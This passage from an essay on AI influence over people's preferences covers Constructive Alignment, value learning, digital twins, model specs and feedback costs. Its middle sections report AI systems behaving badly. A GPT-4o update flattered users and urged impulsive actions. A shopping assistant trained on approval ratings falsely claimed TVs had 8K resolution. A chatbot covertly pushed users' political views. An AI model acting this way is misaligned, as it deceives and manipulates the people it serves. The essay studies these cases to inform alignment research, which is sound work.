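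In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing people's preferences and that developers should therefore set rules for this influence. Their system tries to improve a person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints.

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system doesn't create too much conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values |
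| Reflective endorsement | At the end, the person doesn't regret what happened |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences stay close to where they would have been under some baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | The factual beliefs behind the person's preferences do not, on average, become less accurate |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open |

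Unlike the scores alone, these constraints can distinguish Bob from Diana. If the conspiracy theories are false, they make Bob's beliefs less accurate, so epistemic integrity rules them out. A nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana. Reflective endorsement adds little protection for Bob, because he ends up a conspiracy theorist with no regrets. It does protect Derek, who comes to dislike being a poet.

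Some influence involves no false beliefs. For example, Kanwal and Tran worry that short, exciting videos could reduce people's interest in anything longer. Limiting this kind of influence depends largely on the bounded influence constraint, which needs more work. At each step, the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline must stay below a cap. The sum of these distances over all steps must also stay within a budget.

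The sum penalises good changes more the longer they last. If someone takes up running and their preferences stay one unit away from the baseline, that change uses up a budget of 50 in 50 steps, even if the system does nothing more. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but it limits how far they are from the baseline, so the system may move preferences almost the whole permitted distance at once. Because the measure uses expected preferences, it could also register no influence from a system that was equally likely to push someone to the political left or right. A better formula could fix these problems.

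Choosing the baseline and the limits is harder, and Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave both open. They suggest minimal intervention as the baseline for some systems and a human tutor for an educational system. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention doesn't suit someone whose existing path leads to addiction. Constructive Alignment therefore identifies what developers would need to measure and decide, but it doesn't yet provide a method for training a system, and the paper includes no experiments.

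Kanwal and Tran distinguish the actions a system learns to take from the design of the interaction, which people choose. This distinction is useful for judging evidence from real systems. Influence can arise from training even though nobody wanted it, or from a designer's decision to persuade.

### A model that learned to flatter

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update unintentionally produced a model that tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explains that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over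 time.

The short-term feedback included users' ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, and that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), was that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together.

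This is good evidence that training on approval can contribute to influence that nobody designed. It is weaker evidence about people's preferences, because OpenAI described the model's behavior, not whether its users came to want different things. Several changes also happened at once, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Criticism in words also helped to correct the model. OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up about the problem, so their criticism had conveyed something that the ratings had not. The company also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people enjoy at first but later resent, as it does with clickbait, but it would not have helped Alice, because her satisfaction lasted.

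### Feedback after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides a more controlled test. When people rate advice immediately, they have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself affects their guess, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by making a bad purchase sound good. *RLHS* delays the rating until a model has simulated what the customer buys and whether it meets their needs. The simulation does not depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by misdescribing it.

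The researchers trained some shopping assistants on immediate ratings and others on hindsight ratings, using a larger language model as the rater. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer had it. The assistant trained on immediate ratings said that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings said that none did.

They then tested two such assistants on 200 people, who each received a shopping requirement. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement and could return it. Everyone then gave a second rating. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

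| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so they would have given a developer no reason to prefer the honest assistant. Participants who used the other assistant would have done better on average by buying nothing. As with GPT-4o, nobody instructed the model to mislead people. It learned to do so from a simulated rater, and the behavior carried over to real customers.

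However, the assistants changed people's beliefs but not what they wanted. The researchers had assigned the requirements, and a customer who needed 8K before the conversation still needed it afterwards. Hindsight works in this case because customers can see from the outcome that the assistant's claims were false. If the assistant had persuaded them that resolution doesn't matter, they might have given it a good second rating too. Hindsight is a form of the final-reward objective, so it protects people from false promises but not from the kind of change that happened to Bob. It can also miss harms that appear after the simulation ends.

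### Persuasion by design

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied deliberate influence. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up. This moved their opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions about ten times as much.

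The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The researchers compare the effect to the small influence of campaign advertisements on how much voters like a candidate. They found no clear sign that the effect grew over the eight weeks, which counts against the idea that small covert nudges must add up over time. By contrast, they cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A system that could convert Bob might therefore also be able to reverse the change.

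The experiment provides less evidence about influence that arises from training, because the chatbot followed instructions to argue for one side and did not receive a reward each time someone changed their mind. A system that learned from millions of such rewards might find much more effective ways to persuade people, or might learn to choose the users and topics where persuasion is easiest. The study also measured opinions about one policy, which may be harder to change than tastes in food or videos. To find out whether Bob's case happens in practice, researchers would need to train a system on people's approval, follow the same people over time and compare them with others who did not use it.

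The results also show that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is legitimate. A limit on influence set between the two effects would have allowed the covert campaign and forbidden the open conversation. Many people would make the opposite judgment, because someone who knows that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can argue back or leave.

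## Alternatives to continuing human feedback

The conclusion that a system acting for people over a long period needs their continuing feedback is too strong if the system could work out what they want some other way. It might learn their values completely, calculate what they would want after ideal reflection, predict their answers, or follow general principles that somebody revises from time to time.

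### Learning all of a person's values

A system that understood someone's values well enough could in principle derive every later wish from them. Researchers call this ambitious value learning. *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes the extreme case, in which if the person died tomorrow, the system could keep pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted.

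Most adults' basic values are stable, which is encouraging for this approach. A system that understood why the restaurant owner wanted comfort in September might have worked out that she would want a plan before a live debate.

The weakest premise is that there is a complete set of values to learn. Christiano doubts that "what I want" has a single meaning in many cases, since people give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about how to balance their own welfare against other people's. The system would also have to settle questions that few people have thought through, such as which creatures deserve concern and what to do with technologies that don't exist yet. He thinks it is unclear how to do this even with unlimited computing power.

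Even a system that knew all of someone's values would not always know what they want, because wishes also depend on circumstances. Avery may value pleasant mornings all her life, but the drink that makes them pleasant can change from tea to coffee in a week. The system could learn about the restaurant fire from the news, but it could learn about Avery's taste only by asking her or watching what she drinks.

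Narrow value learning has the more modest aim of learning what a person is trying to do now, such as book an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. The system doesn't pursue very different short-term goals for the sake of the person's deeper values. Once it has booked the appointment, it has learned nothing about what the person wants on Wednesday, so Shah concludes that a narrow learner that acts for a long time needs feedback.

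Christiano defends the narrow approach against the objection that it wastes a very capable system, which could make far better long-term plans than the person could. He replies that some of people's present aims are far-reaching, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources and understanding better what they want, and that a system could pursue these with all its ability. His defence relies on continuing feedback, because the system could keep asking its users about unfamiliar situations as they arose instead of guessing in advance.

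### What people would want after ideal reflection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had developed further together. The AI would act where these wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, so giving him box A doesn't help. Ordinary feedback would reveal the mistake only after he had opened the box.

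The best argument for coherent extrapolated volition is that it distinguishes improvements in people's values from other changes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, asks what the ancient Greeks should have told a superintelligence to do. Going by their own values, they might have asked for glorious deaths in battle. Telling it to do whatever later generations wanted would also have been risky, because the AI would have influenced what they wanted. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would instead look for changes that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. Following feedback doesn't separate these changes from others, as Bob's sincere requests for conspiracy theories showed.

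But the calculation has to reach the conclusions that real people would. Shah replies that the imagined people must have experiences similar to those real people will have, or their conclusions won't be good guidance. If in September a system had simulated the restaurant owner reflecting in a quiet room for a thousand years, she might have come to understand her breakup perfectly, but she would not have rebuilt her restaurant with her neighbours' help after a fire.

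A defender could say that the system should repeat the calculation after the fire, since the ideal person is supposed to know what has happened. But the system would then need new information about her. It would have to know how the fire affected her, not just that it happened, and the best evidence of that is what she says and does afterwards.

Yudkowsky's proposal already leaves some decisions for later. Where what people would want is unpredictable (he calls this "spread") because humanity has yet to make a decision, the AI should keep the options open and wait. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, an early version of the system should call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing. The system also wouldn't run everyone's daily life. Arbital suggests it should stop a hostile AI from killing people but let people choose their own pizza toppings.

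Somebody may also have to check the result. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would give a very weak form of feedback by looking at the predicted outcome and answering only yes or no. He is uneasy about this because many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, and he asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. Arbital describes the same dilemma for the Greeks, who may reject a good future because it lacks glorious deaths if they look at the result, but may miss a fatal error in the calculation if they refuse to look.

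According to Arbital, the whole scheme is too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI, and developers should start with systems that carry out limited tasks. Ideal reflection may be a long-term goal, but until someone can build such a system, it is no reason to stop asking the people who use today's systems what they want.

### Predicting what people would say

If a system could predict Avery's answer perfectly, it would have no reason to ask her. Likewise, an AI that could predict exactly how an oversight committee would judge a proposal could act on that prediction, and holding the meeting would add nothing.

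Some predictions are already close to the limit set by people's own inconsistency. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on digital twins, which are AI models that answer as a particular person after receiving a lot of information about them. In one project, twins given more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans predicted further answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the score people achieved when they answered the same questions again.

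A twin can score well without capturing what makes a person different, because people resemble one another. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether the same twins could predict who would respond more or less strongly than average in 12 experiments on judgement and decision-making. The median correlation was 0.028, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In one experiment, the twins roughly reproduced the average effect of rewording a choice but barely predicted who differed from that average (a correlation of 0.003). Many of these experiments had little to do with the information in the twins' profiles. On questions about political opponents, where party membership was more relevant, the best model averaged 0.222.

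For preference drift, the important test is whether a model can predict how someone's answers will change. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,034 American adults about their finances and the economy three times between September and November 2026. Their system predicted each person's second and third answers from their first answers, their background and the public news released before each later survey.

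| What the system predicted | Correlation with what happened |
|---|---|
| Changes in the gaps between groups over eight weeks | 0.93 |
| The same, leaving out political parties | 0.77 |
| Changes in individuals over eight weeks | 0.089 |
| Changes in individuals during the first four weeks, which were quiet | 0.005 |
| Changes in individuals during the next four weeks, with an election and a fall in share prices | 0.059 |

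The system predicted very well how groups would move apart. Its predictions for individuals were better than chance, but their correlation with how people actually changed was 0.089, so they explained less than 1% of the variation. A system like this would be somewhat useful to a government planning for the public, but almost useless to an assistant that serves one person.

Ordinary accuracy scores can hide this weakness. Depending on the question, 68% to 85% of people gave exactly the same answer four weeks later. A system that copied everyone's last answer would therefore be right most of the time but wrong about everyone whose answer had changed. Expectations about the economy also differ from instructions to an assistant, and an assistant that reads someone's messages would have more information than Lin and colleagues had.

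Giving models more information about events doesn't necessarily improve their predictions of people's answers. In Zhang and Ma's *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), most models predicted answers to a survey from the COVID-19 pandemic with 75% to 80% accuracy. Telling them the date or what had been happening made little difference to their accuracy, although they usually recognised the information.

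Models can also predict changes that never happened. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares simulated people with real people who answered the same questions ten days apart. The real people switched to the opposite side of the scale 8.1% of the time. With one language model, standard simulation methods produced switches 14.9% to 18.1% of the time, while a new method came close to the human rate at 7.4%. With a different language model, the new method produced switches only 0.4% of the time. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) finds that models usually get the direction of changes in national values over decades right, but show movement in countries where surveys found little.

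These results may improve, so the case for feedback shouldn't rest on current models predicting poorly. A stronger reason for feedback is that people need a way to know whether the predictions are right. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, argue that human feedback is critical for aligning AI systems. When a reader put the committee argument to them, they answered that people would have to evaluate what the AI had learned. If the AI did well, people could give less input, but some would probably have to continue because values change. A capable system might also behave differently in use than it did in training.

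The user does not need to check every decision. Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 predictions and the user checks 100 of them at random. The user should find about 5 mistakes if the assistant is 95% accurate and about 20 if its accuracy has dropped to 80%, a large enough difference to notice. Good predictions could therefore replace most of the questions. But if a new preference affects only 1% of decisions, there is a 37% chance that the 100 checks will include none of those decisions.

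The reader also argued that real people are easier to manipulate than a prediction inside the AI. That may be true of pressure or flattery, but a predicted committee would have the usual weakness of a proxy objective. A system optimizing for approval could try thousands of proposals on it in seconds and choose one that the real committee would have rejected.

### General principles and occasional revisions

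OpenAI and Anthropic both publish general principles for their models, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining under human oversight.

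General principles go out of date slowly. A rule about answer length may annoy users within a year, but a principle of helping people pursue what matters to them needs no revision when Avery switches to coffee, because it covers whatever she wants. Being that general, it also doesn't tell a model what she drinks. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's update retired much of the detailed style guidance and added a section on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of people's preferences. A model depends more on this kind of information as its principles become more general.

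The approach assumes that models will judge well between revisions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticises many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, the spec gives the least help in cases that depend heavily on the model's judgement. He also finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. This could mean that good principles rarely need to change, or that feedback has had little effect on the spec's principles.

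Revising the text also doesn't immediately change the models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters, says that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and that OpenAI is exploring new training methods. It compares the update to Anthropic's approach, which also uses written principles to guide a model and make its values more transparent. Under either approach, people have to notice a problem, rewrite the principle and then get a model to follow it, so a change takes effect much more slowly than an instruction in a conversation.

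Both kinds of feedback can operate together. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, as quoted in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, OpenAI promises continuous updates based on feedback and on lessons from serving users. This is slow feedback about the principles, while users give fast feedback about what they want. OpenAI sets the boundaries, and developers and users direct the models within them, so a user who dislikes a boundary can complain about it but can't remove it.

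### When a system should not follow a change

The alternatives above try to serve people's changing wishes with less feedback. Another objection is that a system sometimes shouldn't follow those wishes at all. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs to be released. When he begs, his request is clear, sincere and recent, so a crew that always followed the latest feedback would untie him.

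Some people make similar arrangements for medical care. In an advance directive, a person states which treatments they would accept or refuse if they became unable to decide. Someone with recurring mania may ask in advance for treatment they expect to refuse during an episode.

Ulysses's order should be followed for reasons that don't apply to every earlier wish. He predicted exactly what he would ask for, he knew what would cause it, and he would be untied once the ship had passed the island. Parfit's Russian nobleman is a harder case because his ideals faded over decades of ordinary life. Advance directives can be hard in the same way. Suppose a woman signs a directive refusing any life-saving treatment if she develops severe dementia, and years later she has it but seems to enjoy every day. Her directive may express her considered values, but she wrote it without knowing what her life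 would be like.

Other limits should hold because they protect someone else. If a user tells an assistant never to read a colleague's private messages and then changes their mind, the assistant still doesn't have the colleague's permission, however well it understands what the user wants.

### The cost of asking

Feedback also takes people's time and attention, so an assistant should ask only if the expected harm it could prevent is greater than the burden of the question. This means asking when *p* × *h* > *b*, where *p* is the chance that the preference has changed, *h* is the harm of acting on the old one and *b* is the burden of asking. This assumes that the answer will be accurate.

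Suppose there is a 5% chance that Avery no longer wants tea, and bringing the wrong drink wastes two minutes. The expected loss is 6 seconds, so a question that takes her 10 seconds isn't worth asking. Suppose instead that the assistant is about to buy her a non-refundable $400 flight, and there is a 2% chance that her plans have changed. The expected loss is $8, so the ten-second question is well worth asking. Her travel plans are less likely to have changed than her wish for tea, but a mistake about them would be much worse.

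A system can also ask for feedback only when it is unsure. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a digital twin answered survey questions for a person when its confidence was above 75% and passed the rest to them. It answered 51.1% of the questions itself. On a seven-point scale, its predictions were off by an average of 1.22 points overall, and still by 0.97 points when it was confident. This implies an error of about 1.5 points on the questions it passed on, so its confidence was informative. But an assistant can also be confident about a preference the person no longer holds, so it needs to ask some questions regardless of its confidence.

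People can also answer less carefully when they are asked frequently, as in Anthropic's experiment with permission requests. This is another reason not to ask them about trivial decisions.

### A fixed limit with a changing objective

A system can hold to an earlier decision about one thing while following new instructions about everything else. Suppose Marta has had trouble with gambling and uses an AI assistant to manage her money. In January, she tells it to block all transfers to betting sites until the end of the year, even if she later asks it to make one.

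| When | What Marta asks for | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| January | Save for a holiday | Starts saving |
| April | Save for a training course instead | Switches at once |
| June, at 1 a.m. | Send £300 to a betting site | Refuses and reminds her of the block |
| June, the next morning | Stop saving and pay off the overdraft | Switches at once |
| End of December | Nothing yet | Asks whether she wants to renew the block |

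The assistant chooses the action *a* with the highest *U*ₜ(*a*) from a permitted set *C*, where *U*ₜ measures what Marta wants at time *t*. She can change *U*ₜ whenever she likes by giving feedback, but *C*, which excludes transfers to betting sites, stays the same all year.

The assistant doesn't have to work out whether Marta's judgement was better in January or June, because she settled that in advance for one kind of request. If she has sincerely and permanently changed her mind about gambling by June, the block prevents her from betting for six months. A system that held her to all of her January preferences would also have kept her saving for a holiday she no longer wanted.

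The block can still go wrong in cases Marta did not mention in January. In August, a friend invites her to buy a £2 school raffle ticket, and in October a new app lets people bet on election results but is marketed as a forecasting game. The assistant can make a reasonable guess about each, but Marta knows best what the block was meant to prevent, and she is also the person it is meant to restrain. She could avoid part of this problem by naming someone in January, such as her sister, to decide unclear cases.
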